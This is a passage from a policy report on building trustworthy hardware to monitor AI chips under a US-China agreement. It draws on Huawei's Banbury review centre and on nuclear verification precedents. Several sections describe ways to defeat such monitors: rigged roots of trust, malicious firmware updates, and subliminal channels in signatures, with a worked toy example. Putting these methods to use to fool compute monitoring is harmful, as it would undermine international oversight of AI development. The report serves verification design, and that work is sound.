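The American and Chinese governments each appoint two jurors and jointly appoint three from other countries. Eliminating an entry takes five of the seven votes, so neither government's own two jurors can force or block an elimination alone. The final choice also needs the support of at least one of each government's own jurors, because a winner that either government rejects would be useless. The jury publishes its reasons for every elimination. It can describe attacks on eliminated designs in full, unless the same attack works on an entry still in the competition. In that case, it tells both governments at once and delays publication until after the redesign.

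For the final attack, the jury hires four laboratories, one American, one Chinese and two from other countries, and each attacks all three finalists. A laboratory might go easy on an entry from its own country, but the others have no reason to. Before the competition, every laboratory attacks ten copies of the same commercial enclosure. If one opens eight and another opens three, the jury gives less weight to the second laboratory's failures to defeat a finalist.

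In the final attack, each laboratory gets 25 copies of each entry, ten for practice and 15 for scored attempts, for a total of 60 scored attempts per entry. Another 20 copies are deliberately weakened, for instance by removing a layer of sensors, because an entry that survives without one of its defences probably has some safety margin. Cryptographers test versions of a cipher with fewer rounds for the same reason. The jury holds the last 20 copies in reserve and gives five to any laboratory that succeeds, to see whether it can do so again.

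The jury draws samples at random from a larger batch so that entrants can't select their best work. In the final attack, half the copies come from a factory the entrant doesn't control. If those copies are easier to open than the rest, the design depends too much on one manufacturer's skill. A good result applies only to the batches the laboratories attacked, so the two states would still have to check the devices that arrive at data centres later.

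Each laboratory has $500,000 to attack each finalist, enough to pay one engineer $300,000 for a year and spend $200,000 on equipment. A state that wanted to cheat could easily spend a hundred times as much. To narrow the gap, the laboratories receive complete drawings and all earlier attack reports, which saves them months of work. Their attacks still do not match a national laboratory's best effort, and a laboratory with ties to its government might keep its best method to itself.

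The attacks would cost $9.2 million in total, and 740 samples at $3,000 each would add about $2.2 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting an existing enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years, which implies additional design costs of $600,000 to $3 million for each of the eight teams that build samples. The whole competition might therefore cost between $16 million and $35 million. Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed $30 million programme has to cover much more than the enclosure, so it could fund only a smaller competition.

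The stages add up to 52 months, so a competition that opened in January 2027 would finish in spring 2031, too late for the first monitoring devices. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology. The competition could run while that standard is in use and then supply the permanent design.

If the jury can't agree on one winner, it could choose one enclosure from each bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives both a strong motive to build something the other cannot open. The Prover would have a foreign enclosure around its chips, so the makers must have no way to communicate with the enclosure after delivery. Aarne and Petrie would not extend the swap to the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw and use it to restrict the other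 bloc's chips.

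## Letting rivals inspect closed code under supervision

A monitoring device may depend on code that its owner refuses to publish, such as the source code for Nvidia's firmware. The owner can still let a foreign government examine the code in a controlled room, as Huawei, Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky have done. The British review of Huawei's code found hundreds of defects, but none of the three companies secured lasting political acceptance by allowing these inspections.

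### How a supervised review works

The company and the government first agree on who may enter. The reviewers usually leave phones and storage devices outside and read the source code on computers with no outside connection. They search it with tools the company has supplied or approved. They can normally take out notes and conclusions, but not the code.

Besides reading the source code, the reviewers have to compile it themselves and compare the result with software taken from a product in use, because the company could show them clean code and ship a program built from something else. A reproducible build makes this comparison much easier. With closed code, only the reviewers can make the comparison, so everyone else has to trust them.

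### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The best-documented example is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine Huawei's equipment in British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid for its work, according to the trade publication Verdict. But GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the final say over which products the centre examined, and in later years exercised that power through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

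In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to check that the centre was competent and independent. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, members aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Each year security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, staffing or findings.

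The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). All permanent staff needed the clearance that members of the British intelligence services hold, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. British security officials and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the centre's new building because it would hold all of Huawei's source code.

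The centre's staff reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details so that the British could protect their networks first. They did this in 2019.

Members of the HCSEC Oversight Board could not disclose confidential information without its owner's written consent, but the board published detailed annual reports. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), it concluded that the centre was providing assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". Its conclusions in later reports, through *Annual Report 2021* (2021), were less favourable.

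| Year examined | Product evaluations | Shipped software matched to source | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four pilot products | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No further products validated | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance; minor improvements |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds | Known flaws repaired on schedule; no overall improvement in quality |

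The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. One version of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release cut this to six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The same software shows why reviewers need to examine the compiled program as well as the source. Huawei's rules required developers to copy data with functions that check whether the data fits in the available memory. Some developers had redefined the name of a safe function to call an unsafe one, so a search of the source for the unsafe name could have missed many of its uses. In the compiled program for one circuit board, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions were unsafe.

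The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a deliberate backdoor can look like a mistake and a foreign intelligence service can exploit a real mistake just as easily. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei said it took the concerns seriously. It also quoted the board's description of British oversight as "arguably the toughest and most rigorous in the world".

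Fixing problems took much longer than finding them. In September 2017 the NCSC found that many Huawei circuit boards depended on third-party software, including an old operating system, that would soon lose normal support. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected boards, and about a quarter still needed attention a year later. Monitoring devices spread over many data centres could be just as slow to repair.

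### Matching the shipped software to the source

The centre first tried to match Huawei's shipped software to its source code in 2011. It failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all the source code and had done so by the end of 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the reviewers had been working with incomplete code for years.

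The centre struggled even with the full source code, because Huawei compiled its products on computers that still held files from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes contained different code. Huawei and the centre managed to make the build repeatable for one of four pilot products, but no British phone company could install that version because their networks lacked other software it depended on.

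The centre would accept differences between its own build and Huawei's if it could explain them. For a messy product, this is a more realistic test than requiring identical files, but reviewers could miss a backdoor if they explained a difference wrongly. A monitoring device is new, so its developers can make the build fully reproducible from the start and allow no differences.

By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a routine result of Huawei's engineering. Four British phone companies were using a total of five versions of the same 5G base station, and the patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each company's code separately. Huawei said all the versions came from a global product line. The HCSEC Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on reviews done in other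 countries.

### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020 the British government limited Huawei's role in new networks but kept the centre as part of its plan for managing the risk. In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, restricting the supply of chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American technology.

The NCSC concluded that this undermined the review in two ways. Huawei might no longer be allowed to send equipment and code to its own centre, which belonged to a sanctioned subsidiary. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or make chips with new and untested tools. The NCSC expected that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

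On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that phone companies had to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The NCSC's published reasons do not include the discovery of a backdoor. The US government had been pressing the UK to exclude Huawei for some time, so the technical reasons may not be the whole explanation.

Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to free it from the sanctions. The Oversight Board has since closed. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". It is unclear whether the centre itself still reviews code.

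The Banbury review was good at finding defects, and it let Britain keep buying Huawei equipment for about ten years. But it could not keep Huawei acceptable after a third country, the United States, changed what Huawei could build. A review centre for AI hardware would face the same risk, because American export controls already cover advanced chips.

### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's centres

Microsoft began showing Windows source code to governments in January 2003, and China joined the programme the next month. Microsoft later opened "transparency centers", including ones near Seattle in 2014, in Brussels in 2015 and in Beijing in 2016. Officials could read the code there and run tools on it, but could not change the software customers received.

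Microsoft has published nothing comparable to the Banbury reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many defects the reviewers found or how thoroughly they looked. The political results are clearer. In May 2014, after eleven years of access to Microsoft's code, China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases. Microsoft then worked with a state-owned company to develop a version of Windows 10 for Chinese government users, but the government has since pushed its agencies towards Chinese software. Microsoft's wider programme for governments appears to continue, though the Beijing centre may have closed some years ago.

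Kaspersky let outsiders inspect its code after it had lost the trust of the US government, which in September 2017 ordered civilian agencies to remove its software. It opened its first inspection centre in Zurich in 2018 and about a dozen more later, including one in Massachusetts. In principle, visitors had nearly the access a rival would want. They could read source code, examine updates, and rebuild the software to compare it with the version customers used.

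In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its software to American customers, and from 29 September it also banned updates. Commerce pointed out that Russian law gives Moscow power over the company, that antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and that Kaspersky could use an update to install something malicious or withhold one that customers needed. Even flawless source code would not have resolved these objections. Kaspersky complained that the decision was based on geopolitics rather than a thorough evaluation of its products. It left the American market but has kept centres in other countries. The ban appears to remain in force.

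The Kaspersky case suggests that a government may care less about the code it has read than about who controls the next version. A treaty device would need rules that stop either government from ordering a secret update, however good the original code was. The case offers little evidence on whether supervised reviews find defects, because the Commerce Department did not base its decision on the results of one.

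### GPU firmware and a proprietary root of trust

If Nvidia let Chinese engineers review the firmware for the 10,000 AI chips in the monitored data centre, the engineers would compile the source in the review room and compare the hash of the result with the one each chip reports through remote attestation. The Banbury reviewers had no similarly convenient way to check that deployed equipment ran the code they had reviewed.

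However, a rigged root of trust could sign the expected hash while the chip ran different code. The reviewers would therefore also need to see the start-up code fixed in the chip, the source for the circuits that protect its private key, and the factory's procedure for creating the keys. Checking that the factory made the circuits they had reviewed would require physical inspection.

American engineers would need the same access to Huawei's AI chips if the agreement covered Chinese data centres that used them. Each company would show its most valuable code to engineers from a country with a direct competitor. The two governments could bar reviewers from working for a chip company for several years afterwards, but the reviewers would still remember what they had read.

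Reviewers might keep a flaw to themselves and exploit it later, as they might with published code, but when the code is closed, no independent researcher can find the same flaw and report it. The company could recover some of that protection by giving the same access to experts from several other countries.

The amount of work may be the biggest obstacle. In 2019 the Banbury centre's 39 staff completed 42 product evaluations alongside their other work. At $300,000 per person, a team of that size would cost $11.7 million a year. If a chip company released new firmware every month for five kinds of chip, the reviewers would have to review 60 versions a year. They could probably keep up if each release contained a few small, well-documented changes, but not if they had to start again each time. This is another reason to prefer a separate guarantee processor, provided that its code seldom changes.

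### The minimum terms

A rival should ask for at least the terms below before it relies on closed code. Most address a problem in one of the three cases.

| Subject | Minimum term | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All source code, compilers and build instructions, including start-up code | Huawei sent only part of its source for years |
| Reviewers | The rival chooses them; the company can object only for stated security reasons | A company could otherwise keep out the most capable experts |
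| Tools | The rival brings its own computers and software, which stay in the room | Approved tools may miss a flaw, and US sanctions delayed some of the Banbury centre's tools |
| Build | The reviewers' build matches the shipped file bit for bit | Unexplained differences can hide malicious code |
| Samples | The rival picks devices from working data centres without notice | A contractual problem in 2020 limited the NCSC's choice of products |
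| Updates | No update runs until the reviewers have approved it | One of Huawei's repairs added a command that disabled other defences |
| Findings | Reviewers can take out hashes, test results and full descriptions of flaws; both governments receive them together | Experts at home cannot check a bare verdict |
| Continuity | Both governments grant the necessary legal permission for the life of the device | US sanctions threatened to cut off the Banbury centre |

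The rule on updates will sometimes conflict with the need to repair a dangerous flaw quickly. When it does, the two governments could stop relying on the affected devices until the reviewers have examined the emergency update. This would be safer than trusting the devices while the update runs for, say, 14 days under review, because a malicious update could copy a device's private key in seconds. During the review, inspectors could count the chips and watch the cameras, or the data centre could pause its largest jobs. Pausing would be expensive for the Prover, which gives the company a reason to keep its updates small and easy to review.

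## Developing under classification and convincing a rival afterwards

A government that develops a monitoring device in secret can use its best laboratories without teaching a rival how to defeat the device. But the rival must then rely on equipment whose design it has never seen. This problem has a long history in nuclear arms control, where inspectors also depend on machines that must withhold some information from them.

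### What secrecy protects

The best reason to classify a device is to protect knowledge of its weaknesses. Suppose testers find that a drill entering the enclosure at one corner misses all the sensors. Fixing this would require new enclosures in every data centre, and until they arrive, secrecy may be the only thing that keeps a Prover from exploiting the flaw. In a classified programme, testers can describe such a flaw in full to the designers without worrying what a foreign reader would learn.

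Secrecy also protects intelligence sources. If a spy has told the US government that a Chinese laboratory can use an unusual laser to read keys from a chip, the designers of the enclosure need to know. But the laboratory would learn that it had a leak if the published threat model mentioned the laser, and auditors would have an incomplete list of attacks if it didn't.

A chip company such as Nvidia might show its unpublished firmware source code and circuits to engineers with security clearances, who could then design a tap that misses less of the chip's traffic. Ben Harack and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that treaties may one day cover computing by armies and intelligence agencies. Only people with clearances could install and test monitoring devices in those data centres.

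Many of the people who know most about defeating tamper-resistant equipment already do classified work. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has designed treaty inspection equipment since the 1980s. Cleared teams can also test equipment on the secret technology it is meant to inspect. A 1958 agreement lets the United States and Britain share classified nuclear information, and since 2001 they have tested verification equipment on actual warheads. If a device leaked a secret during a test, it reached only people who were allowed to have it, according to a joint report published by the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2017). Similarly, a cleared team could test a monitoring device on one of the most advanced AI models during training, whereas a public project would probably have to use a model whose owner had little to lose from a leak.

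### Two approvals for one machine

In arms control, both sides must approve the equipment used for inspections. In *certification*, the inspected side confirms that the equipment is safe to allow on site and leaks no secrets. In *authentication*, the inspecting side confirms that it is genuine and gives accurate readings.

A secret design makes the monitoring device harder to certify and to authenticate. Suppose an American laboratory builds the device under classification. In a Chinese data centre, China is the Prover and has to certify a device that might be secretly collecting its information. If the device is in an American data centre, China is the Verifier and has to authenticate it, even though its readings could be false. Alexander Glaser, a nuclear arms control researcher, described the authentication problem to Princeton University (2019). He said a state that owns the weapon, builds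 the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

The secrecy might not last long either, because the Prover's engineers could open the devices in their own building. Classification works better for an attack report or a threat model, which never has to leave the country.

Hosts and inspectors have yet to agree on equipment for measuring secret warheads. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that thirty years of research had produced no system that a host would allow near classified items and an inspector would trust.

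### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, made the first big attempt when they launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996. They wanted to develop a way to verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). Some of this material was still in the shape of weapon parts, and its exact mass and composition were secret.

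The experts' solution was an *information barrier*, which measures something secret and displays only an agreed result. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and the energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes (varieties of the element) it contains. A computer inside the barrier compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a light. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says the barrier would check whether plutonium was present, what its isotopic composition was and how much there was.

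Russian inspectors who came to the United States in the early 2000s were shown a green light instead of the weapon components. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to a story of Glaser's that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

The Initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement that bound anyone to use the equipment. Thomas Shea, who worked on it for the IAEA, had pointed out the lack of any legal commitment a year earlier (Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. But at a later meeting in Vienna, which VCDNP summarised, Shea listed authentication among the unresolved problems. Anything one party did to check the instrument could make the others trust it less. For example, an inspector who has spent a week alone with the machine may be sure that it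 works as claimed, but the host may then suspect the inspector of tampering with it.

### The UK-Norway information barrier

Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire any, so the two teams had to work without secret weapons data. In June 2009 they tested two prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, which the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) called the first field test of the technology. The first version tested for radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for plutonium.

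A later version checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in real plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. The teams tested it in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams, then corrected its calculations and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to find out whether one was easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes all of this work. The circuit diagrams and software are free to download.

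The barrier works in a laboratory. The two governments call it a research tool, and when they wrote about it they were still working out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a real weapons plant.

An exercise in December 2010 showed how secrecy about the surroundings can spoil a measurement. Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and their hosts would not give them the plans of the building or say how the warhead container was made. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts could fool the detector, so they never settled on an inspection strategy. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have the same trouble if they did not know how the cables ran, because they could not rule out a cable bypassing the network tap.

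Norway and the United Kingdom recommend asking why each piece of information is classified. A state could share some of it, such as the layout of a site's security, with its treaty partner in exchange for the same information about the partner's sites, without making it public. The cable plan of a data centre seems like a good candidate for such an exchange.

The precedent supports classified development less than it first appears to, because the secret in this project was in the plutonium and the barrier was open to both sides. With a classified monitoring device, both the data centre and the instrument would contain secrets.

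### Simmons and the hidden message

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked at Sandia on instruments that would be placed in a foreign country to detect nuclear weapons tests there and send back reports. The country that received the reports needed to know that the host had not altered them. The host wanted to read every report before it left, in case the instrument was also being used to spy. Ordinary encryption would have met the receiver's need but kept the host from reading the reports.

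*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the solution, which Simmons called message authentication without secrecy. With an older cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, the host gets the key just after each message has gone out, since it could forge the message if it had the key earlier. Until then, it has to trust the sender. With a two-key cipher, the host holds a key that only decrypts, so it can read each message before passing it on but cannot forge one. The signed reports in remote attestation work on the same principle.

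Simmons then found a way to cheat. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts either one and sees the report it expected. The instrument can send the first form to mean 0 and the second to mean 1, so a receiver who knows the trick gets one extra bit with each message. He called this a *subliminal channel*.

Digital signatures leave room for much more. In a scheme that the cryptographer Taher Elgamal had just invented, the signer has a secret key u and chooses a fresh random number r for each message m. With toy-sized numbers, signing takes two steps:

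1. Calculate x, the remainder when 5<sup>r</sup> is divided by 23.
2. Find y such that ux + ry leaves the same remainder as m when divided by 22.

The signature is the pair x and y. If u = 3, m = 20 and r = 7, then x = 17 and y = 5, since 3 × 17 + 7 × 5 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 22. This signature will pass the host's check with the public key. But anyone who knows u can run the second step backwards and recover r, because 7 is the only number below 22 that fits. If the instrument used r = 7 to encode information, the 7 is a secret message. Real signatures use much larger numbers, so they can hide more.

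Simmons said he first noticed the danger in an American plan to hide a limited number of missiles among 1,000 silos. A sealed unit in each silo, with a cryptographic module made by the Soviet Union, would report whether a missile was present without giving away which silo it was in. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo. The NSA agreed with him in theory and thought the trick would be easy to prevent, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The United States dropped the plan because of its cost. (A reader of the blog doubted some of the history, including the type of missile.)

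A Prover should take seriously the risk that a device will leak secrets through its signed reports. If the device uses a common modern signature scheme and its maker has kept a copy of its private key, it could hide about 256 bits in each report. At that rate, 10,000 devices each sending one report an hour would need more than 350 years to leak a one-terabyte model, but a single report could leak the 256-bit key that protects a stored copy of the model.

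The usual defence is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the device cannot choose between signatures. But the post-quantum signature schemes that NIST has standardised allow many per message. For some schemes, the Prover's own computer could help to generate each random number and check that the device used it. The developers would have to decide how to handle this before they picked an algorithm, and if the design were classified, the Prover could not confirm what they had done.

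By 1988 Simmons thought he had a complete technical solution to the problem of making treaty data trustworthy. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* he linked two or more authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied, and nobody could forge a report without the help of all the others. The Chinese and American double signature suggested earlier for monitoring devices follows the same logic. But Simmons assumed that the instrument measured correctly and that parties would cheat only by tampering with the data it produced.

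Some of this is now routine in nuclear test monitoring. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), Draelos recommended public-key authentication for the worldwide network of stations that listens for nuclear explosions. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2014), the stations sign their data, and switches on their locked vaults report any intrusion. An earthquake reaches stations in many countries, so analysts also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network, and a station that faked its data would tend to stand out. Devices that monitor AI chips lack this check because no outside station can detect what a chip is calculating.

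### Specifications, duplicates and shared custody

Several methods have helped rivals accept equipment used near secrets. The first is to keep the secret out of the equipment's specification. According to the UK government's description of its research, both parties must approve each instrument as matching an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to the agreed tasks.

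A rival can accept an instrument from a nuclear weapons laboratory, as Russia did under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors used a neutron detector to confirm that objects declared to be non-nuclear really were. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the original detector in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty. When Sandia built a replacement, the Russians examined it for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. It helped that the detector was simple and that a true reading revealed nothing about a warhead.

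The specification for a monitoring device could fix the format of its reports, for example at 200 bytes an hour containing the device's number, the period covered and a yes or no about the limit. The Prover could put its own computer on the outgoing cable and block everything else. That would provide much of the assurance needed for certification, even if the Prover knew little about the inside of the device, as long as the signature had no room for a hidden message. It would not help with authentication, because a dishonest device can send a false report in the correct format.

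Supplying more devices than the site needs can help with authentication. The inspecting side picks some at random to take home and dismantle, and the rest go into service. Since the builder can't predict the choice, it risks exposure if it tampers with even a few. However, the examination can miss a flaw that all the devices share, and it reveals the secrets classification was supposed to protect.

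The choice also has to be made before the devices go into use. A barrier that has measured a warhead may hold secret data, so the host won't want to let it leave, but Kütt and Glaser point out that the inspector may need to examine that same machine. A monitoring device that has read an AI chip's traffic for six months poses the same problem. The two states could agree to examine used devices on the Prover's premises and destroy them afterwards, though the inspectors would have to bring their laboratory equipment to the site.

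After the examination, each side has to be sure that the other hasn't touched the equipment. Usually they keep it in joint custody, in a store that takes two keys to open and carries seals from both governments. The designers of CIVET, an early American information barrier, proposed doing the same with data by encrypting the stored measurement of a genuine warhead under two keys, so that neither party could read or change it alone. The two sides could also share control of the private keys that approve firmware updates for monitoring devices.

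British and Norwegian researchers found that custody takes a lot of effort. If one American and one Chinese inspector spent half an hour together on the seals of each of 10,000 devices, a single round would take each of them 5,000 hours, or well over two working years. Custody can also cause quarrels, even between allies. In a British-American role-playing exercise in 2010 and 2011, the monitors had not expected to have to explain why they wanted to carry out certain authentication tasks, and this led to friction with their hosts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

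### Old processors

Kütt and Glaser instead built a barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, traced its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in the chip to defeat an inspection system nobody had yet imagined.

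The computer counts 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. For each group, it squares the difference from the count for a trusted reference object and divides by that reference count. It then adds up the twelve results. If the reference count for a group is 10,000 and the measured count is 10,300, the group contributes 300<sup>2</sup>/10,000, which is 9. Chance alone would contribute about 1 or 2 per group, so a large total means the object probably differs from the reference.

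The prototype could detect small differences in two to three minutes, but the test used two weak laboratory sources, sodium-22 and caesium-137, in a mock warhead. The prototype also needs modern parts to power the detector and convert the signal into numbers, and a cheat could tamper with those parts.

A 6502 processor is too slow to monitor an AI chip. Even at one byte per clock cycle, it would process a million bytes a second, while an Nvidia Blackwell chip can exchange about 1.8 trillion bytes a second with its neighbours. But a 6502 could add up hourly totals from 10,000 monitoring devices and compare the result with the treaty limit in a few seconds. Engineers on both sides could understand every transistor involved in that calculation, though they would still have to trust the modern devices that supplied the totals.

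A processor's simplicity matters more than its age here, and more generally, the simplest possible processor should have final control over what leaves the building. If a complicated processor measures the traffic and a tiny one controls what gets out, the Prover mainly has to certify the tiny one. Most of the earlier barriers relied on more complicated systems. The American one for the Trilateral Initiative used five computers, and a successor ran Windows XP.

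### Comparing objects without learning about them

In cryptography, a *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Glaser and his colleagues Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for verifying nuclear warheads.

The inspector wants to know whether an object is identical to a reference warhead. Both sides fire neutrons through the object and the reference warhead onto a panel of detectors. A direct reading would give away the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads that detector with 700. After a genuine warhead is measured, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to that same detector, it shows 1,200, and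 the excess of 200 is far larger than the chance variation of about 32.

A host with a fake warhead might load a panel to suit it. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which of the host's two panels goes behind the genuine reference warhead and which goes behind the object being inspected. A panel prepared for the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. A host that tried this ten times would have about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection every time.

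Researchers in Princeton tested the idea in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. Their detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so the inspector had no electronics to authenticate. Areg Danagoulian's team at MIT has since tested another method for verifying warheads, according to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*. Neither method has become part of a treaty.

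The comparison is reliable only if the reference warhead is genuine. Arms controllers call this the initialisation problem, and the usual proposal is to take the reference warhead straight from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to defend itself with fakes.

A classified programme might use a similar comparison to show that 10,000 sealed devices were identical without revealing what was inside. Engineers would need a different measurement, since neutrons would not show the fine circuits of a chip. The rival would want the reference to be a device that the state that built it trusted with its own secrets, perhaps one picked at random from an American military data centre. Its use there would be decent evidence that the device did not leak to third parties, but poor evidence against a backdoor that only the Americans could use.

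Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a declared computation followed the rules, without any trusted device. Producing such a proof currently takes at least thousands of times as much work as the computation itself, which rules it out for large training runs. A proof about declared work also would not show what the other chips in the building were doing.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

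Warhead inspectors need a few simple instruments for short visits. Monitoring an AI agreement is a different kind of job.

| | Nuclear inspection equipment | AI monitoring devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Fewer than 24 sets for New START | 10,000 in one data centre |
| Time in use | Minutes per object | Continuous, for years |
| Data handled | 512 bytes for a whole measurement in Kütt and Glaser's prototype | Up to 1.8 trillion bytes a second from one chip |
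| Changes | Sandia's first detectors lasted about 30 years | Firmware updates, perhaps several a year |
| Output | A reading or a light | Signed reports over a network |

Frequent updates are the biggest problem for the classified path. A 30-day examination is tolerable once in a generation. But if the device's firmware changed every three months and the rival took 30 days to check each version, then for a third of the time either the rival would be relying on firmware it hadn't finished checking or the data centre would be running old firmware with known flaws.

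AI hardware is easier to test in one respect, because China has plenty of its own AI chips and models, whereas Norway has no warhead on which to test an information barrier. Chinese engineers could attach a monitoring device to a Chinese cluster, run training jobs of known size and check whether the device reported them correctly. A device could still report accurately during the test and falsely once in use, so the engineers would need to test randomly chosen devices under conditions as close as possible to those in a real data centre.

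Even the United States and Britain, which already shared nuclear secrets, turned to joint design instead of relying on secret development followed by persuasion. Their experts came to see this as a way to authenticate equipment. According to NNSA, the two countries then developed a radiation monitor together so that the host could certify it and the monitoring side could authenticate it at the same time. The Americans and Soviets had done something comparable in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

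### Open designs and classified attackers

A programme could publish the design and keep only the attacks secret. Teams with security clearances would try to break the published device using everything their agencies know, then report some of what they found. Baker and colleagues include intelligence agencies among the possible testers of verification hardware.

This would give the programme skills that no bug bounty can buy, and the testers would not have to reveal how they work. If they do report a flaw, anyone can test it on the published design, so the report is easy to believe even though it comes from a hostile agency.

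When a classified team reports no flaws, a rival can't tell how reassured to be, because it doesn't know whether the team reports everything it finds. In the earlier invented example, a test that finds 80% of backdoors lowered a suspicion of 50% to about 17%. If a classified team found as many flaws and reported them all, a report of no flaws would be just as reassuring. If the team reported only a quarter of the flaws it found, the same report would lower the suspicion only to about 44%, which is too little to be of much use.

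There are good reasons to suspect the second kind. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has discovered or keep it for intelligence work. Jonathan Millen, a computer security researcher, told MIRI that agencies often classify a known attack more highly than the information it exposes. He remembered a senior NSA scientist telling a workshop that attackers had used hidden channels of the kind Millen studied, then refusing to say more.

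Even a helpful change can arouse suspicion if nobody explains it, as the NSA's work on DES did. A team that wants to fix a monitoring device should therefore have to give a public technical reason for the change. That will usually reveal the flaw, since anyone can compare the new version with the old one. The team can still keep secret how it found the flaw.

The arrangement is much better if both governments have such teams. An American agency that finds a way to forge reports might want to save it for use in American data centres. But Chinese engineers could find the same flaw and use it in Chinese data centres, and the American agency cannot know whether they already have. Each government therefore has some reason to get the flaw repaired, especially if it cares more about catching the other side cheating than about being able to cheat. Each can also rely on its own team when that team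 reports no flaws, though it should give little weight to the other team reporting none.

The two governments could strengthen this by requiring any flaw that allows forged reports or spying to be disclosed to both of them within, say, 30 days. Neither could prove that the other was following the rule, but a government that broke it would risk exposure, because a repair or a leak might later show how long it had known about the flaw.

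## Developing jointly with China and other states

A rival's engineers learn more from joint development than from a published design, because they hear which options the other side rejected and why. How much each government reveals depends on the kind of joint work, and the least involved kind produces only a document.

### Five forms of joint work

| Form | What the two sides do | What each side learns | What remains unsettled |
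|---|---|---|---|
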